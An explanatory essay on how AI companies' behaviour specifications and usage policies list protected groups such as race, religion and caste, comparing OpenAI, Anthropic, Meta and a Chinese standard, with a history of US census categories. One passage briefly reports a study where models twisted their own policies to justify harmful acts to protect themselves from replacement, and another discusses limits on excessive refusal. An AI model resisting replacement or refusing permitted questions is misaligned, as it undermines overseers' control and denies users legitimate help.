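# National category schemes in AI behaviour specifications: race, ethnicity, caste and other group labels in rules for globally used models

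## Category lists in AI instructions: the basic ideas

AI companies write rules for how their models should behave, and many of those rules name groups of people by race, religion, nationality, sex or disability. The lists often follow the law or official statistics of one country, usually the United States, while people use the models almost everywhere. A small example makes it easier to discuss whether this mismatch matters and what the companies could do about it.

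Suppose a rule forbids a model to demean people by race or religion, and a user in India asks for a joke about Dalits, the castes that others long treated as untouchable. A literal reader would conclude that the rule does not cover the joke, because caste is a hereditary rank and the rule lists only race and religion. Another reader might treat caste as part of religion because it has a place in Hindu tradition, although Indian Christians, Muslims and Sikhs have castes too. A third might treat it as a form of race because people inherit both. A reader who considers the rule's purpose will probably conclude that mocking Dalits is the sort of thing the rule's writers wanted to prevent. A current model has learned what caste is and may well decline the joke anyway, but the rule does not settle the matter, so nobody could have predicted the answer from it.

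How a category list is read can determine whether a rule protects a group. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public rulebook of the company behind ChatGPT, forbids hateful content against "protected groups (race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability, etc.)", and no developer or user can override that rule. A separate rule against gratuitous abuse does not apply when the user explicitly asks for abuse, such as a roast of themselves. A demeaning joke about Dalits is therefore prohibited whatever the user asks if "etc." includes caste, but otherwise the nearest remaining rule is the one that a user's request can override. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a later update to the rulebook, on August 18, 2026, and list no changes concerning protected groups.

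### How a written rule reaches behaviour

A behaviour specification is written text that tells an AI model, or the people who train and police it, how the model should behave. Published rulebooks are the best-known kind, but the term also covers usage policies, graders' guidelines, and system prompts, which are standing instructions placed ahead of a conversation. The intended readers vary. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) names humans as the primary audience. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in January 2026 that it had written its counterpart, Claude's constitution, primarily for Claude. Either text can affect a model's behaviour in three ways: as training material, as text given to the model when it answers, and as a standard for grading.

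OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes one way to turn a specification into training material. Researchers gave a model the relevant passages of a safety policy, collected answers in which it reasoned about those passages, deleted the passages from the record, and trained a model on what remained. The trained model could then recall the rules without being shown them. Earlier methods used the written rules only to label answers as better or worse, so the model learned from the labels and never saw the rules. This difference matters for category lists because, under the earlier methods, a list affects the model only through the labelled examples. If no example concerns caste, the model learns nothing about caste from the labels.

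The reasons a specification gives can matter as much as its examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small language model on documents about different specifications. One specification explained a set of cheese preferences by a liking for affordable things, the other by a liking for American things. Both copies then received the same further training on the cheese preferences alone (cream cheese over Brie, for instance). Afterwards the first copy preferred cheaper items in fields such as art, transport and fashion, and the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. This toy experiment did not involve protected groups. Still, it seems plausible that when a model learns from examples about race and religion, the stated reason would influence whether it extends them to inherited rank in general or only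 to the categories that American law protects.

Text in a model's context, meaning everything the model has available while composing an answer, can guide its behaviour without retraining. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), a published system prompt, instructs Claude to be "wary of humor or creative content built on stereotypes, including of majority groups". The instruction lists no attributes, so it clearly covers a joke built on a caste stereotype. However, which groups count as majorities still depends on the country. Hindus, for example, are a majority in India but a small minority in the United States.

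Adding to the rules is also the easiest way to localise a model, which means changing its rules or behaviour for a particular country, language or community. An Indian company that builds a product on a general model can add a line about caste to its own prompt, but it has less freedom to remove existing rules. OpenAI lets nobody outside the company override its top-level rules. For ChatGPT and its other consumer products, it has also committed to avoid localisation that overrides anything above the lowest tier of its rules, except to comply with the law. Local developers can therefore fix an omission in a top-level list, one product at a time, but they can't remove an unsuitable entry.

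Grading is the least visible route and may be the most important. People or other models score answers against the text, and developers use the scores to train a model or decide whether it is ready. In the deliberative alignment procedure, a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, had access to the safety policies. Anthropic has Claude use the constitution to rank possible responses, and trains later models on the rankings. Joe Carlsmith, who helped write that constitution, said at Yale Law School in March 2026, speaking for himself, that creating and grading training data is a more important use of such documents than instructing the model directly. If he is right, the grader's interpretation of "race" or "religion" is often the one that matters.

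Graders disagree, and small changes in wording can change their verdicts. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) gave judge models individual statements from three companies' specifications as rubrics, with examples of good and bad answers, and asked whether responses from 16 models complied. They found that precise wording could change the verdict dramatically, so much that judges failed answers that kept to the spirit of a statement. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) compared twelve models on cases where principles conflict, and traced part of their divergence to contradictions and ambiguities in the specifications. Anthropic reports that the training signal becomes mixed when a specification gives no clear guidance on such conflicts. These last results concern conflicts between principles, but an unclear category could plausibly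 have the same effect. If one grader counts caste as protected and another does not, training rewards both answers.

Models do not always behave as their specifications say they should. Ahmed and colleagues measured how well models followed their own developers' specifications, and average scores ranged from 84 percent for an Anthropic model to 64 percent for a Google one. The models are from 2025, so the exact figures are out of date. Still, a model may treat a group well even if a list omits it, and a complete list does not guarantee good conduct. The same caution applies to a benchmark, a fixed set of test items for scoring and comparing models, whose designers have to decide which groups the items mention.

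### Attributes, groups and kinds of list

An attribute is a dimension on which people differ, such as race, caste, religion or disability. A group is one value of an attribute, such as Dalit, Hispanic or Catholic. A category scheme is a set of attributes and the groups within each. Everyday language confuses attributes with groups, and so does the OpenAI rule, which lists attributes under the term "protected groups". The rule names actual groups, including gay people, Christians and white people, only in its worked examples.

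The two layers often come from different places. An author might copy the attributes from an anti-discrimination statute and the groups from a census form. Or the author might list only the attributes and leave the groups to whatever the model learned from its training data, or to what a grader in Manila guesses an American company meant. The layers also fail differently. The caste joke exposes a missing attribute, which an author can fix by adding a word. But a rule that names ethnicity can still fail if the people applying it divide ethnicity into Hispanic and not Hispanic, as American official forms long did. That division puts nearly everyone in Kenya in the same group, and a check of the rule's wording would not reveal the problem.

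Lists of attributes may be closed or open. A closed list covers only the attributes it names, so a park sign that bans dogs and bicycles doesn't ban goats. An open list adds "etc.", "other status" or a general test, as when the sign also bans anything else that disturbs visitors. With a general test, readers know what to look for, but with a bare "etc." they have to infer it from what the named items have in common. If an open list names race, most readers would include caste because the two are similar. Language, region of birth, occupation and parenthood are harder to decide. OpenAI distinguishes parenthood from race in its examples, where the model should refuse to write "no white people" in an advertisement for a roommate but should agree to write "no parents".

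Carlsmith comes close to arguing that lists matter little once models have good judgement. He says that models already understand moral common sense, and that strict rules can make them worse because they follow the rules where their own judgement would have done better. On this view, a closed list is dangerous because the model may learn that caste is an acceptable target, and a long list is mostly unnecessary. OpenAI answers a similar objection by saying that intelligence alone does not settle questions of value, and that people need a public text to check behaviour against. Its test for a good rule is whether one reader can write an answer that another reader recognises as clearly following or breaking the rule. The rule about race and religion fails that test for the caste joke, even if the model has good judgement.

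Li and colleagues compared a specification containing only rules with two longer versions, one that also explained the values behind the rules and one that added more detailed subrules. In one of the two models they tested, the share of cases in which the model twisted its own policies to justify a harmful act fell from 20 percent with rules alone to 12 percent with subrules and 2 percent with explanations. The scenarios involved models protecting themselves from replacement, so the result applies to lists of human groups only by analogy. Still, it gives some reason to expect that adding a sentence on why the listed attributes matter would help more than lengthening the list.

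A residual category is the group within an attribute, such as "other" or "none of these", for everyone who doesn't fit the named groups. If a school form asks which language a child speaks at home and offers English, Spanish and "other", then "other" is the residual category. The form works in towns where hardly anyone ticks "other", but where half the parents tick it, the school learns very little about which languages those children speak at home.

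Who does the classifying also matters. People can classify themselves (self-identification), as when a patient ticks a box for ethnicity at a clinic, or someone or something else can classify them (ascription), as when a police officer notes a driver's apparent ethnicity. The two methods can produce different labels for the same person. AI models mostly ascribe. A user may mention being Dalit, but the target of a joke is usually absent, so the model has to infer from a surname, a village or a turn of phrase whether the joke is aimed at a group and which one.

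### When a scheme is parochial

A category scheme is parochial if its divisions come from one society's history and, in the places where people apply the scheme, do not match the differences the rule is meant to address.

Whether a category scheme is parochial depends on where it is used rather than on where it came from. Employers in Northern Ireland record whether their workers come from the Protestant or the Catholic community, for reasons specific to the history of that place. A rule against sectarian insults that used the same two categories would also be useful in Glasgow, where some football supporters trade abuse along the same line. In Thailand, the rule would put almost everyone in the residual category and miss the insults Thais actually exchange.

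Every category list comes from somewhere, and a borrowed one may fit, so origin alone is not a defect. Some critics object more broadly. *Culture in the Code* (2026), which applies ideas from anthropology to AI, counts among the field's faults "imposing external categories on communities that did not author them". That objection is about authorship, and there may be good reasons of fairness to care who writes the categories. But a community can find an outsider's list serviceable and dislike one that its own government wrote. Misfit alone does not make a scheme parochial either. A committee from forty countries might settle on "African, Asian, European, other", which could work nowhere. A parochial scheme may be worth keeping at home and changing abroad, while the committee's would need replacing everywhere.

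Whether a category list fits depends on the rule's purpose as well as the place where it applies. A rule about demeaning jokes needs the categories people use to demean one another. A rule about sunburn advice needs skin tone, and race is a poor guide to that in any country. The list alone therefore can't show that a scheme is parochial. In the opening case, race and religion are also recognised categories in India, whose constitution forbids discrimination on both, as well as on caste, sex and place of birth. If that rule is parochial, it is because of the categories it omits.

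### Why compare with censuses

States have long experience with category lists of this kind. A statistical office chooses categories, tests the questions on real people, publishes the counts and handles complaints from people who could not find themselves on the form. When it changes the form, it may also need a crosswalk, a table that converts counts or labels from one category scheme to another so that old and new figures stay comparable. People who write AI rules face many of the same choices with far less practice. The comparison is weak in one important respect, because a census counts people and a rule governs conduct towards them. A rule against insults only has to identify the insult, without assigning everyone to a category as a census must. A community of two thousand may be too small to appear in a published table but can still be the target of insults. Each census form also serves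 a single country and can ask people what they are, whereas a globally used model usually has to guess. Evidence that a census question works is therefore good evidence of how people in that country understand its words, but only indirect evidence that a rule using those words would protect them.

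## What published AI rules say about race, religion, caste and other attributes

OpenAI's Model Spec contains two rules that depend on which group a person belongs to, and they describe groups in different words. In the edition of October 27, 2025, the rule on hateful content bars slurs, insults and any language that demeans or dehumanises "protected groups". The list of these groups runs from race to disability and ends in "etc." The rule allows depictions of such material in educational or critical contexts, as long as they do not endorse it.

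The other rule, "Uphold fairness", applies mainly when the model helps someone make a decision. OpenAI tells the model not to favour or disadvantage anyone because of "demographic details or protected traits", except where the law or the context calls for it. The rule names only one attribute, age, as an example of a distinction the model may draw, because some services have age limits. "Demographic details" presumably covers more than "protected traits", since the rule uses both phrases. Caste is a demographic detail by any ordinary standard, and every census of independent India has counted the Scheduled Castes, the official category that includes most Dalits. A model that ranks job applicants by caste surname therefore breaks the fairness rule fairly clearly, but whether its joke about Dalits breaks the earlier rule depends on what "etc." covers in that rule.

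The worked examples under the hateful-content rule nearly supply a general test. When a user asks for reasons to put Christians in camps, the assistant in the approved answer declines to advocate interning people "based on religion, race, or identity". When a user wants to taunt a gay schoolmate, it declines to write taunts about "someone's identity". Caste is surely an identity in this sense, but so is supporting a football club or a political party, and the text doesn't specify whether contempt for those supporters would break the rule.

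OpenAI may have a fuller definition internally. It says that the public version may not include every detail but is fully consistent with the behaviour the company intends. If graders work from a longer internal list, their verdicts on caste could be consistent, but outsiders couldn't predict them from the public text.

### What root-level authority does to a list

Both rules have the highest of the Model Spec's five levels of authority, which are, in descending order, root, system, developer, user and guideline. Until September 2025, OpenAI called the top level "platform" and gave it the same authority as the system level. Now even OpenAI's own system messages cannot override a root rule.

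The model should not let lower-level text influence how it interprets a higher-level rule. An Indian developer who adds a line about caste to a prompt gets the desired protection, because users of that product cannot cancel it, but the line does not change the meaning of "etc." in the root rule. That meaning would also stay the same if the developer wrote that caste does not count.

OpenAI has committed not to localise its stricter rules except to comply with the law, and that exception could widen or narrow protection. Indian law makes it a crime to abuse a member of a Scheduled Caste by caste name in public view, so compliance could add caste to the rule. Uganda's 2023 law against promoting homosexuality could restrict what a model says to gay users, although it wouldn't require the model to insult them. OpenAI promises to be transparent when it significantly adapts behaviour to local laws,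 especially where the change could affect fundamental rights. This promise covers ChatGPT and the company's other consumer products. OpenAI encourages developers who build on its models to do the same but doesn't require it.

Root status also makes a list harder for outsiders to change. In describing how it collected public views on the Model Spec, OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt changes the higher they sat in the hierarchy. It distinguished changes of principle from clarifications, where the existing principle already supports what a participant wants but the wording is unclear. Adding caste to a list that ends in "etc." looks like a clarification, so someone in Nepal who asked for it would have a reasonable case, but OpenAI is most reluctant to make changes at the root level.

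### The later editions

OpenAI published a larger revision on October 29, 2026, following the August 2026 update and a smaller one in December 2025 that mainly added principles for users under 18. The October revision reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The entry in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces the company's notices, covers context, memory, personalisation, oversight, side effects, some behavioural defaults and the removal of most detailed style guidance. It mentions neither protected groups nor the fairness rule. This is reasonable evidence that OpenAI made no major change to either, though a release note could easily omit a small edit.

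The structure around the two rules seems to have survived. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new edition with the old and found the red-line principles unchanged and the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. The October 2025 edition lists the localisation commitment among those principles, so it presumably still stands. Mowshowitz also found that OpenAI had moved one rule, on controlling the side effects of a model's actions, from root level to user level. Developers and users cannot override a root-level rule, but OpenAI can still change its level when it revises the spec.

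Two features of the new edition could affect how models treat groups that the list omits. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". The hateful-content rule does not list caste, so caste is one such situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) also reports a new default on following relevant social norms. In applying that default, a model might notice that educated Indians regard a caste slur as shameful, but also that people in some villages use it every day. A root rule outranks a default, so norms that accept a slur could not excuse hatred of a listed group. For an unlisted group, the model's response would depend a good deal on whose norms it considered relevant.

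### The categories inside the examples

The Model Spec's examples, which show readers and probably models how to apply the rules, also contain categories of their own. In one fairness example, a user asks for a score for a proof of the Pythagorean theorem, first under the name Mike and then under the name Maria. The model should give both proofs 5 out of 5, and a score of 4.5 for Maria counts as a violation. An American reader may take Maria to be a woman and possibly Hispanic, while in Italy or Poland the name suggests only a woman. The example works in all three countries because the right answer is to ignore the name. But a test built from such pairs would measure bias against Hispanic people only where the name suggests that someone is Hispanic.

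Another example asks for scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, by ethnicity and parental education. The approved answer reports average totals of 1228 for Asian students and 1083 for white students, and notes that socioeconomic status and access to good schools influence the differences. Refusing would be a violation, because the model should not avoid discussing differences between groups. The American categories are appropriate here because the College Board, which runs the test, uses them to publish its results. But "Asian" includes both the children of Indian engineers and those of Hmong refugees, and using the same categories to discuss school results in Malaysia would be a mistake, though the example doesn't call for that.

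The phrase "less mainstream" is harder to defend. Under a user-level rule on objectivity, the model should give proper cultural context when it presents "less mainstream cultural, religious, or political traditions or institutions", and should represent the group with respect. The rule's example is the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. To many of the tens of millions of Pashtuns, whose customary law it applies, the jirga is thoroughly mainstream. The phrase makes sense only from an outside viewpoint, which the rule does not specify. A reader in Kandahar could equally see the American jury as the unusual tradition that needs context.

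The approved answer is good. It explains that people value jirgas as a source of locally trusted decisions and that some rulings have drawn criticism for departing from national law or human rights standards. The rejected answer calls the jirga a tribal council that modern courts should probably replace. In an example a few lines earlier, a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day. There the approved answer is an enthusiastic yes, and an answer that goes on to discuss marginalised communities is a violation. The approved answers include criticism of the jirga but not of the holiday, partly because one user wants information and the other wants reassurance. Even so, a grader who learned from both examples might conclude that familiar institutions need less scrutiny than foreign ones. The simplest fix would be to drop "less mainstream" and require context wherever the user is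 likely to need it.

The examples also bear on what "etc." covers. In one, a self-described short, balding computer science professor asks for a roast, and the model should oblige because height, baldness and occupation are, according to the example's title, "non-protected characteristics". In another, the model writes an advertisement that excludes parents. These are the clearest cases in the two neighbouring sections on hatred and abuse that involve an attribute outside the list, and in both the attribute is unprotected. The people protected from taunts, internment or exclusion in the hateful-content examples are gay people, Christians and white people, whose attributes the list does name. A literal-minded reader could infer that "etc." adds nothing. An example in which the model declined to demean a caste, or the speakers of a minority language, would do more to prevent that inference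 than another general sentence.

Mowshowitz made a related criticism of the examples that OpenAI added in October 2026. He wrote that many have overdetermined answers, so they don't show what to do in difficult cases. All but one of the older examples about protected groups have the same problem.

### "No white people" and "no parents"

The exception is a pair of requests to write an advertisement for a flatmate in Brooklyn. The requests are identical except that one specifies "no white people", which the model should refuse, and the other "no parents", which it should write. The approved answer to the first explains that a racial exclusion would be discriminatory.

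American housing law does not draw this line. The Fair Housing Act forbids discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex, disability, national origin and familial status. Familial status, which Congress added in 1988, chiefly protects pregnant women and people who live with a child under 18. A separate provision forbids advertisements for the sale or rental of a dwelling that indicate a preference or limitation on any of these grounds. It applies even to an owner who lives in a building with no more than four units, who may otherwise choose tenants on most grounds without breaking the act. In 1972, in *United States v. Hunter*, a federal appeals court applied the provision to a newspaper that had printed a notice for an apartment in a "white home".

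It is disputed whether any of this applies to flatmates. In the leading case, *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommate.com* (2012), a website asked users about their sex, their sexual orientation and whether children would live with them, and used the answers to match people. The federal appeals court for the western states held that the act does not cover the choice of a flatmate. It read "dwelling" as a whole independent home, partly because regulating whom people share a home with would raise serious constitutional questions about privacy and intimate association. Brooklyn is outside that court's territory, and a New York court could take another view.

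Either way, the Fair Housing Act does not distinguish between OpenAI's two advertisements. If the western court is right, neither breaks the act. If it is wrong, "no white people" is unlawful, and so is "no parents" insofar as it excludes someone who would bring a child. Familial status does not cover every parent, since a woman whose children are grown may live with no minor. The Civil Rights Act of 1866 does single out race in property dealings, but when the Supreme Court revived that act in 1968, it noted that the act does not prohibit discriminatory advertising. State and city rules complicate this further, though OpenAI probably did not derive the example from them.

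More plausibly, OpenAI followed a common moral intuition. Many people think that refusing to live with someone because of race is bigotry, while refusing to live with someone's toddler is a preference about noise. Americans broadly share that intuition, but so do people in many other countries, so it may be wrong to call it an American custom. The pair does show that "protected" in the Model Spec cannot simply mean "protected by American housing law", since that law protects families with children. OpenAI has made its own selection of protected attributes without explaining how.

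The selection leaves open the very common case of a woman advertising for a female flatmate. American housing regulators have long tolerated single-sex advertisements where people share living areas. But gender is on OpenAI's list, so by analogy with "no white people", the model should refuse to write "no men", which most flat-hunters would find absurd. The fairness rule allows distinctions that context requires, but the hateful-content rule, which covers the racial advertisement, has no such clause. A model with good judgement would probably write the flatmate advertisement, but it would have to look beyond the example to justify doing so.

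The approved answer would also break the Model Spec's root-level rule against facilitating illicit behaviour if a court found an advertisement excluding parents unlawful. This tension may have grown with the October 2026 edition, which, according to Mowshowitz, gives more emphasis to preventing violations of applicable law when it explains what root rules are for.

### Anthropic's lists

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, as of November 2026, prohibits discriminatory practices on the basis of protected attributes, "including race, ethnicity, religion, national origin, gender, sexual orientation, caste, or disability". The word "including" makes the list open. Ethnicity, national origin and caste are missing from OpenAI's list, and neither list includes age.

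The policy's other lists name different attributes. A clause on biometrics prohibits using the models to infer people's race, sexual orientation or sex life, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. This wording follows the European Union's AI Act of 2024 almost exactly, which explains why it mentions trade unions. The list is closed, and it omits caste, ethnicity and disability. Software that guessed a person's caste from a photograph would therefore fall outside this clause, although other parts of the policy, such as those on privacy and discrimination, might well prohibit it. Another clause prohibits practices that exploit people, including on the basis of "age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation", a phrase that also closely resembles one in the AI Act.

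So a single document from an American company contains one list in the style of anti-discrimination law and two that follow European legislation, and a term can appear in one clause but not the next. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the clauses address different dangers. Inferring someone's trade union membership is a reasonable concern even if cruel jokes about trade unionists are rare. But the appearance of caste in one clause doesn't mean that the others cover it.

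Some of the policy's protections do not depend on its list of attributes. The policy prohibits shaming or critiquing people's bodies on the basis of size or shape, which the discrimination clause does not name. It also prohibits humiliating or bullying individuals, whatever their group, so a cruel message to a Dalit classmate would break that rule even if the policy did not mention caste. A caste joke about nobody in particular is a less certain case, because the clause that names caste covers discriminatory "practices or behaviors", and it is unclear whether a joke is one.

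All these rules address users, meaning anyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products, from individuals to companies that build on the models. Anthropic can warn, slow down, suspend or cut off those who break the policy. Someone who asks Claude for a hiring filter that removes Dalit applicants has broken it whether or not Claude writes the filter. Anthropic also runs real-time safeguards that may block some outputs, so the policy can affect what users see, but Claude's instructions come from the constitution. The January 2026 edition prohibits Claude from facilitating illegal discrimination against users based on protected characteristics, though that passage does not list the characteristics. Claude very likely treats caste as one of them, but the evidence would have to come from Claude's behaviour, because the usage policy mentions caste in a rule that customers must follow.

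The policy requires users to obey the laws of their own jurisdiction, so an employer in India must follow Indian law on caste and an employer in France must follow French law on ethnic data, without Anthropic having to write either into its list. Anthropic may also tailor restrictions for certain government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. The policy has no equivalent provision for private customers.

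### Google, Meta, MLCommons and China

Some rules do not list attributes. The December 2024 version of Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bans hatred and hate speech without naming any. Google's guidelines for what its Gemini app should produce have referred to discrimination based on a "legally protected characteristic". This wording adapts to local law, if the reader knows which law to apply. Caste is a protected characteristic in India. American federal law does not name it, but Seattle has banned caste discrimination since 2023. It is therefore clear that the phrase covers caste in Seattle, but unclear whether it does in Houston.

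AILuminate, the safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses the term "sensitive" rather than "protected". Its hate category centres on content that demeans or dehumanises people on the basis of sensitive personal characteristics. "Protected" suggests legal protection, while "sensitive" is closer to the language of privacy. The terms don't always cover the same characteristics. For example, many countries treat income as sensitive, but few protect it by law.

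Of the American companies, Meta has the most specific list, although it wrote the list for posts on its social networks rather than for a model. The January 2025 version of its Hateful Conduct standard protects people on the basis of race, ethnicity, national origin, disability, religious affiliation, caste, sexual orientation, sex, gender identity and serious disease. The standard also gives partial protection to other groups. It covers age when an attack combines it with a protected characteristic, gives occupation some protection on the same condition, and protects migrants and refugees from the most severe attacks. Meta's licence terms for its Llama models prohibit unlawful or harmful discrimination in employment, credit, housing and other essential services, without naming the groups protected.

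The Chinese state sets its list in a national standard on basic security requirements for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The standard includes discriminatory content among the risks that providers must control, and lists discrimination by ethnicity, belief, country, region, sex, age, occupation and health, with a final entry for other kinds. The Chinese word for the first entry is *minzu*, which in official usage refers to the peoples that the state recognises, and there is no separate entry for race. Region is included with good reason, because prejudice against people from particular provinces, above all Henan, is a familiar problem in China. A list copied from an American one would have missed it. The professor's roast would also look different under this list, because it names occupation, although a joke that a professor requests about himself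 is hardly discrimination.

The Chinese list affects how models are tested. A technical document of February 2024, which preceded the standard, set minimum numbers of test questions for each risk. A provider's bank of at least 2,000 questions should include at least 50 for every kind of discrimination on the list. Occupation is therefore guaranteed as many questions as ethnicity, while sexual orientation falls under the residual category and has no quota of its own. To limit excessive caution, the document also required providers to test ordinary questions on subjects such as ethnicity, belief, sex and health, and allowed their models to refuse no more than 5 percent of them. OpenAI's SAT example sets a similar requirement without a numerical limit.

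### The lists side by side

The table compares the attributes named in each document's main list. It covers only the clause on hatred or discrimination, so an attribute missing from the table may appear elsewhere in the document.

| | OpenAI, hateful-content rule, October 2025 | Anthropic, discrimination clause, November 2026 | Meta, Hateful Conduct, January 2025 | China, GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
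| Race | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Ethnicity | no | yes | yes | yes (*minzu*) |
| Religion or belief | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Country or national origin | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Region within a country | no | no | no | yes |
| Caste | no | yes | yes | no |
| Sex or gender | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Gender identity | no | no | yes | no |
| Sexual orientation | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Disability | yes | yes | yes | no |
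| Health or disease | no | no | serious disease | yes |
| Age | no | no | in combination | yes |
| Occupation | no | no | in combination | yes |
| Kind of list | open | open | mostly closed | open |
| Addressed to | the model and the public | users | users | service providers |

Only religion and sex or gender appear in all four lists. Race would too if *minzu* counted as race, which is doubtful. Sexual orientation and disability appear in all three American lists but not in the Chinese one, although its "health" category may cover some disabilities. Caste appears in two lists. Region appears only in the Chinese list. No list includes language, although people mock one another's accents in many of the countries where these models are used.

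The rows make the lists look more alike than they are, because they match words that almost none of the documents defines. OpenAI and Anthropic write "gender" where Meta writes "sex" and "gender identity", so trans people may belong under one heading or two. None of the four lists comes with a definition that separates race from ethnicity or settles whether Sikhs and Jews are religious groups, ethnic groups or both. Two graders could agree that ethnicity is protected and still disagree about whether an insult to Hausa speakers, Sicilians or Texans is ethnic.

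## How the American categories were made and how they entered AI research

When a rule does not define race or ethnicity, AI researchers have often used American categories, such as Asian, Black, Hispanic and White. The United States government settled on this list only in the 1970s, mainly to enforce civil-rights law. For nearly two centuries before that, it had counted people under other categories and for other reasons.

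### From free and enslaved to Hispanic

The first American census, in 1790, sorted people into free white males aged 16 and over, free white males under 16, free white females, all other free persons (including free Black people), and slaves. The count had to separate the free from the enslaved because the Constitution gave each state seats in Congress according to its free population plus three-fifths of its slaves. Congress added the distinction between white people and other free people, which the Constitution did not require, and the age split, which showed roughly how many men could work or fight.

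Mixed ancestry became a category in 1850, when census enumerators began to mark people as white, black or mulatto. Race theorists wanted the figures because some of them believed that Black and white people were separate species whose children would be sickly and infertile. By 1890 the census had eight racial categories, four of which (black, mulatto, quadroon and octoroon) described people of African ancestry. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, connects this preoccupation with African ancestry to the southern politics of the time. Enumerators had to distinguish quadroons (one-quarter black ancestry) from octoroons (one-eighth or less), and the Census Office itself thought the results had little value. The finer terms soon disappeared. From 1930 enumerators were instructed to record anyone with any Black ancestry as Negro, which was the "one-drop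 rule" that several southern states had written into law.

The census added other groups as immigrants arrived. The national form listed Chinese from 1870 and Japanese from 1890, while Congress was restricting immigration from Asia. From 1920 to 1940 it also listed "Hindu" as a race, which enumerators applied to Asian Indians of every religion, including Sikhs. In 1930 it added "Mexican" for people who were born in Mexico, or whose parents were, and who were not definitely white, Negro, American Indian, Chinese or Japanese. Politicians seeking to limit Mexican immigration wanted the count, which came to about 1.4 million. The Mexican government and Mexican American organisations protested, partly because American law still tied naturalisation to race. The 1940 census went back to counting most Mexicans as white.

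Until 1960, the census enumerator usually decided a person's race. Residents began to classify themselves as the Census Bureau moved to postal forms, in 1960 and more fully in 1970. The same racial label could therefore reflect an enumerator's impression in 1950 and a person's own answer in 1970.

The Hispanic question came from efforts to measure disadvantage. Mexican American and Puerto Rican organisations argued that they could not prove discrimination in jobs and schools while official figures counted most of their members as white. In 1970 the census asked a sample of households whether each person's origin was Mexican, Puerto Rican, Cuban, Central or South American, or other Spanish. Some residents of the central and southern United States ticked "Central or South American" by mistake. In 1976 Congress ordered agencies to collect figures on Americans of Spanish origin, and the 1980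 census put the question to everyone. It stayed separate from the race question, so a person could be Hispanic and white, or Hispanic and Black.

### The federal standard

By then agencies were collecting figures that they could not compare. In 1977 the Office of Management and Budget, the part of the White House that supervises federal statistics, issued a common standard, now known as Statistical Policy Directive 15. The office said that the categories had no scientific or anthropological basis. Their purpose was to make records compatible, mainly for civil-rights enforcement. Politics also influenced who was placed in which category. Early drafts classified people from India as white, for example, and Indian American associations that wanted recognition as a minority helped get them moved to the Asian category.

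| | 1977 | 1997 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial groups | American Indian or Alaskan Native; Asian or Pacific Islander; Black; White | five: those of 1977, but with Asians and Pacific Islanders (including Native Hawaiians) in separate groups | the groups of 1997, with two additions in the same question: Hispanic or Latino; Middle Eastern or North African |
| Hispanic origin | separate question, or a fifth group in a combined one | normally a separate question | one of the seven groups |
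| Answers allowed | one race | one or more races | one or more groups |
| Middle Eastern and North African people | White | White | a group of their own |

The 1977 standard gave a person of mixed ancestry the single category that best reflected how the community saw them. In the 1990s many parents of mixed-ancestry children objected to having to choose one category. The Office rejected a "multiracial" category in 1997 and instead let people mark more than one race, which they first did in the 2000 census.

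The separate Hispanic question remained a problem because many people who said they were Hispanic then found no race on the list that fitted them. They chose "some other race", a residual category that the census adds to the standard. In 2020 about 50 million people chose it, alone or with another race, more than chose Black. After years of testing, the 2024 revision merged the race and Hispanic questions. It also took people of Middle Eastern and North African descent out of the White category. Mickel notes that many of them do not consider themselves White.

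Agencies originally had until March 2029 to adopt the 2024 standard. In September 2025 the Office gave them another six months, and in December the government's chief statistician said the administration was reviewing the changes and might reverse some of them. At the start of 2026 the standard was still formally in force, but its future was in doubt and agencies could still use the 1997 questions. Nearly all the American records behind AI datasets follow the 1977 or 1997 groups anyway.

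### The separate list in civil-rights law

The federal standard supplies groups, but the list of attributes that places race beside religion, sex and disability comes from anti-discrimination law and grew over time. The Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 protected the right to vote regardless of "race, color, or previous condition of servitude". President Roosevelt's 1941 order on jobs in the defence industry named race, creed, colour and national origin. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A southern opponent of the bill proposed the late amendment that added sex. Later statutes added age, disability, veteran status and genetic information, and in 2020 the Supreme Court held that firing someone for being gay or transgender is sex discrimination.

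The 1964 act doesn't list races, and it protects white workers as well as Black ones. But officials could hardly detect a pattern of discrimination without counting workers by race. From 1966 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the act, made larger employers report how many of their workers were "Negro", "Oriental", "American Indian" or "Spanish American". Employers usually classified their workers by sight. These four groups, plus a remainder for everyone else, are close to the ones that the 1977 standard made official.

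The American census does not ask about religion, and a 1976 law prohibits compelling anyone to disclose their religious beliefs to it. A team testing a model for bias can therefore take its racial groups from a government form but has to invent its own religious groups. This may be one reason why AI tests that use American categories have such similar racial groups and vary more in their other groups.

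American federal employment law protects workers on all five attributes that OpenAI's hateful-content rule names, but this is weak evidence that the list came from American law, because many other countries protect the same five. The omissions are better evidence. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 also names language, political opinion, social origin, property and birth, and United Nations bodies read "birth" as covering caste. American employment law names none of these, and the American companies' main lists largely omit them too, although Anthropic's and Meta's include caste.

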